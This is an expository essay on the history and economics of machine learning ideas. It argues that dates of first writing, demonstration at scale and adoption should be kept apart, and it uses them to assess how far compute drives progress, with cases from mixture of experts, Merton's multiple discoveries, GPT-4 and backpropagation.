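# When machine learning ideas are written down, shown to work and adopted: the three dates and what they say about compute

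## The three dates of an idea and the argument from simultaneous discovery

Mixture of experts is a neural network design that combines several specialised sub-networks, the experts, with a small network, the gate, which sets how much each expert contributes to the output for a given input. Jacobs and colleagues described the design in 1991, and Shazeer and colleagues scaled it up for language models in 2017. By 2024 companies were building it into large models such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, according to the short history in *Horseshoe Mixtures-of-Experts (HS-MoE)* (2026).

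Many ideas in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs fit themselves to data instead of following rules written by a programmer, have three dates. Someone writes the idea down, someone (often someone else) later shows that it works on a problem of serious size, and later still it becomes ordinary. Many writers hold that growth in compute, the computing power used to train and test models, sets the pace of progress more than individual insight does. Some add that the same idea tends to occur to several people at about the same time, which would make sense if ideas arrive once their ingredients are available. The gaps between the dates matter because both claims are about timing, and mixture of experts could be dated to 1991, when it was written down, 2017, when it was shown to work at serious size, or 2024, when it had become ordinary.

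### First writing, demonstration at scale and spread

The first writing of an idea is the earliest document that states it fully enough for a reader to build it. This can be a paper, a thesis, a technical report or a patent. Private thoughts do not count because almost nobody can date them. The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan tried in 1935. He estimated that it took an average of 176 years to get from the first thought of an invention to the first working machine or patent, then 24 years to the first practical use and 14 more to commercial success. The 176-year figure is the least reliable of the three because it depends on dating a thought.

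Even with a document in hand, people can disagree about how complete it has to be. The original mixture of experts combines the predictions of K experts like this:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(X)\, f_k(Y \mid X)$$

Here X is the input, f_k is expert k's prediction of the output Y, and g_k is the weight the gate gives that expert for that input. If every expert has some weight, every expert has to run, and doubling their number roughly doubles the computation. The 2017 version sets most of the weights to zero and skips those experts, so a model can have far more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) while the computation for each piece of text stays manageable. The idea dates to 1991 if it means combining experts through a gate that depends on the input, but to a later document if it means running only the few experts that matter. There are several candidates for that document,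 as *Mixture of Lookup Experts* (2025) lists seven other works on the design between 2001 and 2017.

The historian of science Simon Schaffer has questioned the habit of treating a discovery as a single event in one person's mind. Dating a document instead of a mental event avoids only part of his objection, because somebody still has to choose which document to date.

Demonstration at scale is the first public result in which an idea beats the established method on a task the field cares about. The result usually comes from a benchmark, a shared test that compares methods using the same data and scoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains that many philosophers of science drew a related distinction between conceiving an idea, which they thought no method could capture, and justifying it, which proceeds by applying criteria. Demonstration at scale is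 narrower than justification in this sense, because an idea can have excellent theoretical support before any public result shows it beating the established method.

Disputes about when a method was shown to work concern the size of the test, the strength of the rival method and how much credit the method deserves for the result. A method that wins on a small problem can lose on a large one, and vice versa. Credit is harder to settle because developers of large systems rarely change one thing at a time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was the best open model at the time and used a tenth of the compute of the next best, Llama 3, according to *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The comparison shows that DeepSeek's combination of changes worked, but not how much its changes to mixture of experts contributed, because the team also used a new form of attention (the mechanism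 by which a model relates one part of a text to another) and trained the model to predict several pieces of text at once. The date of demonstration may also be too late, since it counts only public results and a company may know that an idea works long before anyone outside does.

Spread is the period in which the idea becomes a normal part of new systems. It has no single date, since adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Citations are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are rather poor evidence. A paper may cite an idea to reject it or as a courtesy to its founders, and authors still cite Jacobs and colleagues 35 years later whether or not they use the original design. The share of new systems that contain the idea is a closer measure of spread, but it requires a decision about which systems to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable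 AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. An idea would need to appear in 43 of these 85 models for a majority, and the result would depend on who had decided which models were notable.

It would also treat a model that millions of people use as equal to one that hardly anybody runs. An alternative is to weight systems by use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) does something similar for open models, those whose parameters anyone may download, by tracking downloads, the number of new models that people derive from each one, and shares of the market for running them. The same method could follow an idea from model to model. Any measure needs a threshold, though, and there is no agreed one. *Mixture of Lookup Experts* calls the design "a widely used architecture", which could mean that a fifth of new language models use it or that most do.

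### Compute and FLOP

Compute is an amount of arithmetic. A neural network in operation carries out a very long series of additions and multiplications, and each such step on a pair of decimal numbers counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The similar-looking FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a machine and is easy to confuse with it. For most recent language models a rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

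$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training procedure works out how to correct it. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A chip that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s would need 1.2 million seconds, or about two weeks.

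In a mixture of experts that skips most of its experts, N includes only the parameters that run for a given token. The model can therefore be large in total and still take little compute to train for its size, which partly explains why builders of very large models returned to a design from 1991.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, the quarterly supply would rise almost 250-fold in six years. So when an idea succeeds several years after it was written down, much more compute is nearly always available by then. That coincidence alone cannot show that the idea needed more compute to succeed.

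### The argument from simultaneous discovery

The claim that discoveries come when the time is ripe predates computers. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued for it in 1917. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Their examples include calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and the telephone, by Bell and Gray. Four decades later the sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples, the name still used. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) noted that the hypothesis was itself a multiple, because scientists, historians, lawyers and Marxists had repeatedly arrived at it independently over a century and a half.

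The argument from simultaneous discovery starts with two people who independently make the same discovery. Had either died young, the other would still have made it, so the discovery did not depend on one person, and its cause must be something the two had in common. Merton proposes the knowledge and tools that their culture had accumulated, together with a problem that had drawn the attention of enough investigators. The pattern is clearest in inventions that combine two existing things. Once there were boats and steam engines, a steamboat was a short step, and several men took it. The airplane, by contrast, could not be built until there was an engine both light and powerful. People who emphasize the importance of compute will compare that engine to the modern AI chip, though versions of their view differ in how much they rely on the comparison.

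In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton went further than the list required and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once are the "residual cases" that need a special explanation. Most discoveries in textbooks have one name attached, which he explained by arguing that news of a discovery stops the other people who were on their way to it. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises this by calling single discoveries "forestalled multiples", and reports that Merton's evidence was how much scientists worry about being first. *Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's popular book *What Technology Wants* (2010), cites the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who wrote that he had dropped a set of questions when he saw several other authors begin to follow the same line.

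Clancy observes in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of multiples proves only that independent discovery is possible. Other evidence is needed to show how common it is. Merton was more careful than many who borrow his argument, and wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. A list of multiples includes the people who succeeded and omits everyone who worked on the same problem and failed, so we cannot learn from it how many people have to try before success becomes likely. If funders reduce that number to one or two for the sake of efficiency, a discovery that had looked inevitable might not arrive for a long time.

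He also gave exceptional people a role. He held that a scientist of genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, and that without that scientist many others would still make the same discoveries between them. His account allows for those discoveries to come later, so a discovery that did not depend on one person may still have come ten years sooner because of that person.

The argument is weakest on what happens after a discovery. Merton argued that the additional discoverers in a multiple are not necessarily superfluous, because a discovery does not automatically become part of science. Many findings went unnoticed in print until somebody made them again, and two or three announcements have a better chance of reaching an audience than one. The clearest example in *Convergence* is the physicist and historian Spencer Weart's study of nuclear research during the Second World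 War. Secrecy kept seven teams apart, yet six of them arrived at the same formula for judging whether a chain reaction would sustain itself. Four of the six treated it as mere theory, while two built it into their experiments, and one of those two went on to make a bomb. Shared knowledge had made the formula a multiple but did very little to determine who would use it, or when.

### Twins, rediscoveries and premature discoveries

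Merton's definition of a multiple covers discoveries made independently, whether at about the same time or years apart. The difference hardly mattered to his argument that no single person was indispensable, but it matters a great deal for questions of timing, so separate names help. A twin is a multiple whose independent versions appear within about a year of each other. A rediscovery is a multiple in which the later finder did not know of a version published years earlier.

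The 1922 list by Ogburn and Thomas includes both near-simultaneous discoveries and discoveries made decades apart. Four observers saw sunspots in 1611, soon after the telescope had come into use, and the natural explanation is that a necessary tool had just become available. But the list also pairs Saccheri's work of 1733 on the geometry of parallels with Lobachevsky's of 1840, and Kant's nebular hypothesis of 1755 with Laplace's of 1796. Mendel's laws of heredity appear under 1865 and again under 1900, when three botanists rediscovered them. Ogburn and Thomas knew that such wide gaps needed special explanations. They also had to judge when two accounts were alike enough to count as one discovery, a problem similar to the dispute over how complete the first written account of an idea must be. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's version of 1571 and Harvey's of 1616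 differed too much.

A twin suggests that a tool arrived, a result appeared or a problem became popular shortly before it, but doesn't show which. A rediscovery shows that the means of discovery existed much earlier. Mendel found the laws of inheritance in 1865, so the 35 years before their rediscovery cannot have been a wait for the means to find them. Something else kept the laws from becoming widely known. Both kinds of multiple are equally strong evidence against the idea that a discovery depends on one genius, but only twins support the view that a discovery appears as soon as its inputs allow. A list that mixes the two therefore overstates the case for that view.

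The border between twins and rediscoveries is not sharp. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, separates simultaneous from repeated discovery. He counts as simultaneous a founding theorem of theoretical computer science, which proves that the logical problem of satisfiability is as hard as any in a very large class. Stephen Cook published it in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973. That gap is too long for a twin as defined here, but rather short for a rediscovery.

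Darwin and Wallace raise a different difficulty. Their papers on natural selection appeared together in 1858, and the pair is a standard example of simultaneous discovery. But their earliest full accounts of the theory are 14 years apart, because Darwin had already set it out in an essay in 1844. The publication dates coincide because Wallace wrote to Darwin with the same theory, which prompted Darwin to publish.

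An idea that is already on paper may have to wait because compute or some other tool is lacking, or because its originator is isolated. Konrad Zuse had a working binary computer in Germany in 1941, but for decades hardly anyone in Britain or the United States knew about it. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed a third reason, prematurity, in his 1972 essay *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*. He wanted a way to call a discovery "ahead of its time" that did not simply restate that people had ignored it. He defined a discovery as premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical, or generally accepted, knowledge.

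Stent's example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA is the substance of heredity. Biologists could read the paper and follow the experiments. But most chemists then thought DNA was a monotonous molecule, far too simple to carry hereditary information, so there was no way to connect Avery's result to anything else they believed. Better laboratories alone would not have provided one. Stent considered it appropriate to ignore premature claims, according to Hook's description in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a volume of replies to Stent, because a community that chased all of them would be overwhelmed by false leads.

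The criterion has an obvious weakness, which is that people mostly judge in hindsight, when the connection is easy to see, whether the steps were missing or were there and nobody looked. It is still useful for machine learning because it gives historians something to check. If a lack of compute held an idea back, researchers at the time should have understood it, tried it, and complained in their papers about small machines or slow runs. If the idea was premature, they should have seen no reason to try it, and should have started to take it up when a new result connected it to what the field already accepted, whether or not machines had improved by then.

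## What the compute-driven view predicts for each date

A shortage of compute can hold up an idea at several points. It can keep people from having the idea at all, it can keep them from finding out whether the idea is any good, or it can leave them with a good idea that is not yet worth the trouble of using. People who hold the compute-driven view may mean any of these, and they often do not say which. A letter for each makes them easier to discuss:

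- Claim A: researchers need compute to think of the idea.
- Claim B: researchers need compute to tell good ideas from bad ones.
- Claim C: compute makes the idea worth adopting.

Claims A, B and C can all be true together, but they concern different dates. Claim A is about when an idea is first written down, claim B about when it is shown to work at scale, and claim C mainly about when it spreads. If a claim is right, the date it concerns should fall soon after the necessary compute becomes affordable for many different ideas, and independent groups should reach that stage at about the same time.

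Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* makes a similar division among possible sources of algorithmic progress. Such progress lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. It could come from theoretical insights that everyone can use at once, insights that only help on faster hardware, or improvements found through experiments that take a lot of compute. The article also notes that in several fields, including chess programs and solvers for logic problems, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. Insights that everyone can use at once would not explain why the two contributions match. If faster hardware makes old insights useful or allows more experiments, however, algorithms should improve along with it, as the economist Robin Hanson noted in 2013.

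Epoch AI accepts this conclusion only tentatively, and there are other explanations. For example, money and talent flowing into a field would improve both its hardware and its algorithms. The argument also supports only claims B and C, because nothing on the list is evidence that people need hardware to have the idea.

### Needing compute to think of the idea

The best case for Claim A is that, although thinking of an idea takes no FLOP, machines determine which problems researchers encounter. Someone who trains only small networks will not run into the problems of large ones and has no reason to look for solutions. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a related complaint in the 1970s. He compared the human optic nerve, which he credited with about ten billion edge-detecting operations a second, with the computers then available at Stanford, and found a gap of more than a millionfold. Albanie's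 *Reflections on 2025* quotes him calling this deficit "a major distorting influence in current work". If researchers spent their time working around the limits of their machines, many of their ideas may have been about how to do that.

Claim A predicts that the dates when ideas are first written down will cluster. When compute reaches a new level, several groups should write down the same idea within a year or so, and hardly anybody should have written it down before. There should be many twins and few rediscoveries. A complete description of an idea from long before the compute existed is evidence against claim A for that idea, and a handful of such cases among a field's most important ideas would largely refute the claim.

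As with mixture of experts, people can disagree about whether an early document is "complete", and a supporter of claim A can always reply that it lacks the one detail that makes the idea work. Historians therefore need to decide what counts as complete before they look up the dates. Twins can have other causes too, so a twin supports claim A only if both groups had recently gained access to more compute and something they saw with it suggested the idea.

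### Needing compute to tell good ideas from bad

The comments under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a December 2022 post by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, contain a useful argument about claim B. Erdil and Besiroglu had used about a hundred computer vision models to estimate how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to progress on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, more than three quarters of the algorithmic progress came from using compute better, and the rest from using data better.

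One commenter took the study to mean that a pause on large training runs would do little to slow AI down. Such a pause would limit the size of a single run, but people who look for better algorithms use their compute "in many small runs, not big runs", so their work would continue. The commenter estimated that permanently stopping runs from getting larger would only about double the time until advanced AI arrives, and perhaps not even that.

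Another commenter replied that the study could not support this conclusion. Comparing old and new models shows how much compute the new methods save, but not what would have happened if compute had stopped growing, because researchers found those methods by spending compute on trial and error. The commenter therefore argued that "algorithmic" progress is really compute progress. In this view, there are always more than enough ideas, and compute lets people find out which ones are good. Without compute, the commenter wrote, we are left with trivia, such as that somebody invented residual networks (in which shortcut connections let a signal skip layers) in 1989 and could not use them.

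Anyone who argues from this example gives up claim A entirely, whether or not the date is right. If someone had the idea in 1989, nobody needed the computers of later decades to think of it. That leaves claim B and perhaps some of claim C.

The first commenter answered that nobody had denied the need for experiments, and that the dispute was about their size. In this commenter's view, people who develop more efficient versions of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, mostly run small experiments and extrapolate the results to larger models, so they generally know how a big run will turn out before they try it. Another participant was less sure, because some techniques for storing a model's numbers with less precision seemed to work much better in models above a certain size, and an experiment that is small compared with the largest models can still use a tremendous amount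 of compute.

The two main commenters disagree less than their tone suggests. One is discussing a limit on single runs while chips keep getting cheaper, and the other is discussing a halt in compute altogether. Small experiments could continue in the first case but would stop multiplying in the second. The date when an idea is shown to work depends on which kind of compute the demonstration needs. If many small runs are enough, demonstrations should follow the total supply of compute for experiments. If a large run is necessary, they should follow the size of the largest runs, and only a few organisations will be able to produce them.

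The post gives another reason to be careful with such comparisons, which is that estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the level of performance the analyst picks. An old method can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, which makes the new algorithms look unimportant, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes the algorithms seem to explain everything. Erdil and Besiroglu found that this choice could change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten.

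Claims B and C can be difficult to tell apart, as the correction of one rule shows. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a compute budget between the size of a language model and the amount of text it learns from. The rule was wrong, and a team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 in work known as Chinchilla. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) offers two explanations for the delay. The first, a version of claim C, is that the error did little harm until training runs became very large, and people found it fairly soon after that. The second, claim B, is that finding it took a set of very expensive training runs. The commenter who defended small runs mentions the same discovery as an example of cheap experimentation, but a set of runs can be small next to the models it informs and still cost far more than a university can pay. Both claims predict the delay,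 so this example does not show which is right.

Claim B predicts that demonstrations will cluster in time, while good ideas will first be written down at scattered dates, among many bad ones. Before researchers can afford a decisive test of an idea, they should disagree about it or ignore it. Once they can afford the test, more than one group should soon run it. A long delay at that point would be the strongest evidence against claim B. If a method won a benchmark in 2012 on equipment that an ordinary laboratory could have bought in 2004, something other than compute would account for the eight-year delay. A theorist who reliably picked out the winning ideas before anyone ran a large test would also count against the claim.

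To check this, we need to estimate the minimum compute for a test that would have convinced people at the time. The compute that the successful team used is only an upper limit, since teams often use more than they need because they have it.

### The production function for ideas

Economists have a compact way to write down the relationship behind claim B. A production function gives the output of some process in terms of what goes into it, and for ideas it can take this form:

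$$\text{new ideas per year} = \delta \, R^{a} \, E^{b} \, S^{\phi}$$

R is the number of researchers, E is the compute available for experiments and S is the stock of existing ideas. The constant δ sets the overall scale, and the exponents determine how much each input matters. If a and b are both 0.5, quadrupling either experimental compute or the number of researchers doubles the yearly output. A negative φ means people find the easy ideas first and each new one takes more effort. A positive φ means existing ideas help people find others.

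The research organisation Forethought uses a simple economic model of this general kind, in which research effort faces diminishing returns. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate even if the number of chips stayed fixed. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, which is a serious obstacle if claim B is true. Forethought argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

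The formula above assumes that researchers can make up for missing compute. With both exponents at 0.5, a field that loses three quarters of its compute can keep up its output by hiring four times as many people. The strong version of claim B denies this. Without machines to run experiments on, more researchers only add to the pile of untested ideas. The function would then look more like this:

$$\text{new ideas per year} = \delta \, S^{\phi} \min(R,\; kE)$$

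Here k is the number of researchers that one unit of compute can keep busy, and the scarcer input determines the output. There is little evidence to choose between the two forms. A reader of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* asked a similar question about performance, which was whether better algorithms can replace compute. One of the researchers replied that their model assumed they can, but that the data could not test this because hardly anyone trains models with an unusual mix of the two. Data on research budgets have the same problem if spending on staff and chips rises together.

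Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that models of this kind also tend to leave out innovations that help only in large runs. If such innovations are important, the function should also include the size of the largest run as an input. It also needs a rule for when an idea counts as new. Studies usually measure improvements by the compute they save, so an idea enters the data when somebody shows that it works, even if somebody else described it long before. A production function that fits such data well is therefore evidence for claim B but provides very little evidence about claim A.

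### Compute that makes an idea worth adopting

A team that switches to a new method has to rewrite its software, learn how to tune the method and risk an expensive training run on it. The switch makes sense only if the benefit outweighs the effort and risk. The usual measure of the benefit is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain performance and the new one takes 10^20, the gain is 3x. When the gain grows with the amount of compute, a method can be worth adopting for large runs but not for small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found experimentally that some gains grow with compute.

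Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* contrasts two pictures of where improvements come from. In one, each improvement gives the same gain at every scale, and researchers draw improvements from a single pool. More compute may let them draw more often but does not change what is in the pool. In the other, there are many pools, and each becomes "unlocked" when the largest runs pass the size at which its improvements start to matter. Researchers then explore that pool more thoroughly as more of them can do runs of that size.

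Under the second picture, a delay makes a discovery more powerful and harder to miss. A method that gives a 3x gain today might give 100x if people found it years later and used it in much larger runs. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. A good version would then beat the older design, the LSTM, by perhaps 1,000x, and a badly built one by perhaps 100x, so a researcher who tried it would not need much skill to see that it was better.

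Forethought writes of "finding" improvements, which doesn't distinguish writing an idea down from noticing that it works. Somebody can describe a method before its pool opens, but anyone who tries it then will see little benefit and may reasonably drop it. So the pools give us a reason to expect clusters of demonstrations and of adoption, but an idea can first be written down at any earlier time.

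Gains can also shrink as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that removing low-quality text from the training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, small experiments can lead a team to adopt a method that will stop working with more compute, as well as to give up one that would have worked later.

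Claim C predicts that methods will spread as compute grows, starting with the largest runs. Groups with small budgets may keep the old method for years, with good reason. The claim would be weaker if a method spread among small and large users at the same time, spread while the size of runs stayed flat, or sat unused for a long time among people whose runs were already large enough to benefit.

DeepSeek-V3 took only a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, and export controls limited its Chinese developer's access to the best chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the innovations that helped DeepSeek most were ones that work best at scale. DeepSeek could still benefit from them because its run was enormous by the standards of a few years earlier, and a company that cannot buy more chips has a stronger reason to save compute. This does not fit a simple version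 of claim C, in which the company with the most compute adopts such methods first. Claim C is more plausible as a claim about the size of the run than about who has the most chips, but even then it should account for how much the developer wants to save compute.

### A toy model of noticing and switching

A toy model shows how far apart noticing and adopting can be. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of

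$$G(C) = \left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{0.15}$$

where C is the compute of a training run in FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP the gain is 1x, so the new method is no better than the old one. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by about 1.4. It reaches 2x near 10^17 FLOP, and we can assume that researchers notice it there, since smaller differences are easy to confuse with the effects of careful tuning. It reaches 10x near 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and we can assume that this is enough to repay the cost of switching. If the compute in a typical run grows fourfold a year, the time between the two points is

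$$t = \frac{\ln(10/2)}{0.15 \times \ln 4} \approx 7.7 \text{ years}$$

This formula does not include the year someone first wrote the idea down. Suppose, for example, that typical runs reach 10^17 FLOP at the start of 2015.

| Idea written down at the start of | Gain large enough to notice | Gain large enough to switch | Wait from first writing to switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2015 | late 2022 | about 32 years |
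| 2014 | 2015 | late 2022 | about 9 years |
| 2020 | at once (already more than 5x) | late 2022 | about 3 years |

Compute affects all three ideas in the same way, but the waits in the last column differ by almost thirty years, mainly because some ideas were written down much earlier than others. A historian who saw only the idea from 1991 might conclude that the field had neglected it for a generation, while one who saw only the idea from 2020 might conclude that the field adopts good ideas promptly.

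The 7.7-year gap depends on the assumed exponent and the growth rate of compute. If the exponent were 0.3, the gap would fall to 3.9 years. Forethought reports that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6x at 10^15 FLOP and 28x at 10^17, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.33 and a gap of about 3.5 years. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the original exponent would give a gap of nearly 12 years. If the exponent were zero, a method that was 2x better would stay 2x better however much compute grew, and would never reach the 10x needed to justify a switch.

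Groups also differ in how much compute they have. A group with a thousandth of the typical group's compute would reach each point about five years later. The order in which groups adopt a method is therefore better evidence for claim C than the average date.

A careful team could run tests at 10^16, 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP and see gains of about 1.4x, 2x and 2.8x. These points form a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the team could extend it to a 10x gain years before anybody could afford a run large enough to show one. This is roughly what the defender of small runs describes researchers doing. The method works as long as the line stays straight, which the data filtering result gives some reason to doubt. Where it does work, recognising a good idea takes thousands of times less compute than the idea needs to be worth adopting, so claims B and C predict quite different dates for it.

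### What the GPT-4 example dates

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defends a very strong version of the argument from simultaneous discovery. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy. Two of them also wrote the study of ImageNet.

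Most of their historical examples use the date of invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Bell's and Gray's lawyers filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937, but that is the date of a working machine, so it is closer to a demonstration than to a first written description.

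Their example from AI is GPT-4, which is a demonstration at scale. They infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. By then, language models built on the Transformer were several years old. The example therefore cannot show that the ideas inside GPT-4 appeared when compute allowed, which the comparison with aluminium and the telephone would require.

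The short gap is also fairly weak evidence. GPT-4 needed a certain amount of compute, so nobody could have trained it that way before that compute existed. The example does show that an organisation with enough money acted within two years. OpenAI could have waited, so this is informative, but mostly about willingness to spend. An idea would count against Barnett and colleagues if it could have succeeded on old hardware and did not, which rules out a model that needed the newest chips.

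Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, agrees that one technology makes others possible and that several people often notice at once, but he disputes that the course of technology is fixed. His best example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues count among the things that separate civilisations developed independently. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. That explanation has the same form as claim C, since the idea existed but what would have made it useful was missing. Drago is not convinced, because people could have pushed carts themselves.

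He writes that "diffusion is not the same as invention" and accuses the essay of being unfalsifiable. If its defenders can reply that Mexico got wheeled transport in the end, no evidence could count against its claim. He also points out that donors funded OpenAI in its early years without expecting a return, so choices that did not follow the usual incentives helped produce GPT-4.

Drago is right about the version of the argument that sets no time limit, but the problem is easy to fix. Someone could claim that a group will publicly show a method working within three years of the first affordable test. Because this claim specifies one of the three dates and a time limit, a single well-documented case could contradict it.

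### Why feasibility is easier to forecast than timing

In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern gives a different reason to separate the dates. The essay starts from a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers correctly foresaw much of the technology of the next two decades. Very few of them got rich from it, because they were off by several years about when it would happen, and other people had the success. We can forecast that something is feasible just by knowing that nothing rules it out, but to forecast the date we need to know when the last missing part will arrive, and people often don't know which part that is.

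Virtual reality is one of Gwern's main examples. People foresaw it in the 1950s, more than half a century before adequate computers and screens existed, and kept trying to build it in the meantime. Jaron Lanier, who led some of the early attempts, blamed the cost of components. Gwern considers multiple invention the rule, but many of the essay's examples are spread over many years rather than simultaneous. Several attempts fail, then one succeeds and everyone forgets the failures. Claims B and C predict this pattern of early ideas and late successes, which is evidence against claim A.

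The essay also describes a 1970 report by the British researcher Donald Michie on a poll in which most AI researchers expected human-level machines in 10 to 100 years. Michie added that they largely agreed that "the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations". Gwern estimates that the computers of the time fell short by a factor of at least a million, which would take 40 years to make up if computing power doubled every two years. Anyone who had known the size of the gap could have said that success was decades away, though not which method would succeed. Moravec made a similar estimate of the gap in the 1970s by comparing computers with the optic nerve.

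Complaints about slow machines are good evidence that compute held an idea back, but their absence proves little. Most of the researchers in Michie's poll did not think hardware was the problem, though they had perhaps a millionth of the compute they needed. Gwern adds that researchers have no incentive to announce that their field should wait twenty years for better computers. An estimate of how much compute the smallest convincing test would have needed is more reliable than a search for complaints.

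Delays can also continue after the hardware is ready. Palmer Luckey founded the virtual reality company Oculus, which Facebook bought in 2014 for more than two billion dollars. He said that someone could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, and a year later for about $500, but "nobody was paying attention to that". If he is right, the components were available for several years before anyone used them to build such a headset, and none of claims A, B and C explains that delay.

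## Backpropagation, derived many times before it spread

Backpropagation, the procedure that nearly all modern neural networks use to learn, became popular after a four-page paper appeared in *Nature* in October 1986. But a student in Helsinki had described the general method in 1970, and an engineer had used a closely related method to plan flight paths in 1960. The delay is longer than the one Palmer Luckey described in virtual reality, and it is much better documented.

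### How backpropagation works

Consider a small network with two layers of adjustable weights. It takes input numbers $x_i$, uses them to compute the values $h_j$ of some hidden units, and uses those to compute an output $y$:

$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big), \qquad y = \sigma\Big(\sum_j v_j\,h_j\Big)$$

The weights are w and v, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This calculation is the forward pass. If the output should have been d, the error is

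$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-d)^2$$

To reduce it, we need to know how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change, one for each weight, make up the gradient. The chain rule of calculus gives them, starting from the output:

$$\delta = (y-d)\,y(1-y), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial v_j} = \delta\,h_j$$

Here δ is the effect on the error of a small change in the total input to the output unit. A hidden unit affects the error only through its weight v_j, so we can carry δ back through that weight and continue one layer down:

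$$\delta_j = \delta\,v_j\,h_j(1-h_j), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \delta_j\,x_i$$

In a deeper network, the same step repeats for every layer. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error, so w_ji becomes w_ji − ε ∂E/∂w_ji, where ε is a small positive number. The process then starts again.

Suppose a network has one input, x = 1, one hidden unit, weights w = 0.5 and v = 1, and a target output of 1. The forward pass gives h ≈ 0.622 and y ≈ 0.651. The backward pass gives δ ≈ −0.079, so the derivative is about −0.049 for v and −0.019 for w. With ε = 1, v rises by about 0.049 and w by about 0.019, and the output becomes 0.659, slightly closer to 1.

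The forward and backward passes together take only three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. In the rule of thumb for training compute, the backward pass accounts for four of the six operations per weight, two to carry the error signal back and two to compute the weight's own derivative. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives the same factor of three for the multiplications in any calculation that consists of additions and multiplications and ends in a single number. Backpropagation also needs more memory, because the computer must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

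The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to nudge one weight at a time, rerun the network and see how the error changes. With n weights this takes n + 1 forward passes, so a network with 10,000 weights would need more than 3,000 times as much computation as with backpropagation. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, experimented in the 1950s with a learning machine that estimated derivatives one at a time this way. According to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, the machine's failure helped turn him against neural networks.

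### Derivations in control theory and numerical analysis

The first versions of backpropagation came from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. In a flight path divided into stages, the aircraft's state at each stage depends on its previous state and on how the pilot sets the controls. To improve the path, an engineer needs to know how each setting affects the final result, and can compute these effects by working backwards from the end. Henry Kelley did this in his 1960 paper *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths*. Arthur Bryson presented a similar method for multi-stage allocation problems at a Harvard symposium in 1961, and Stuart Dreyfus soon simplified the derivation to use only the chain rule.

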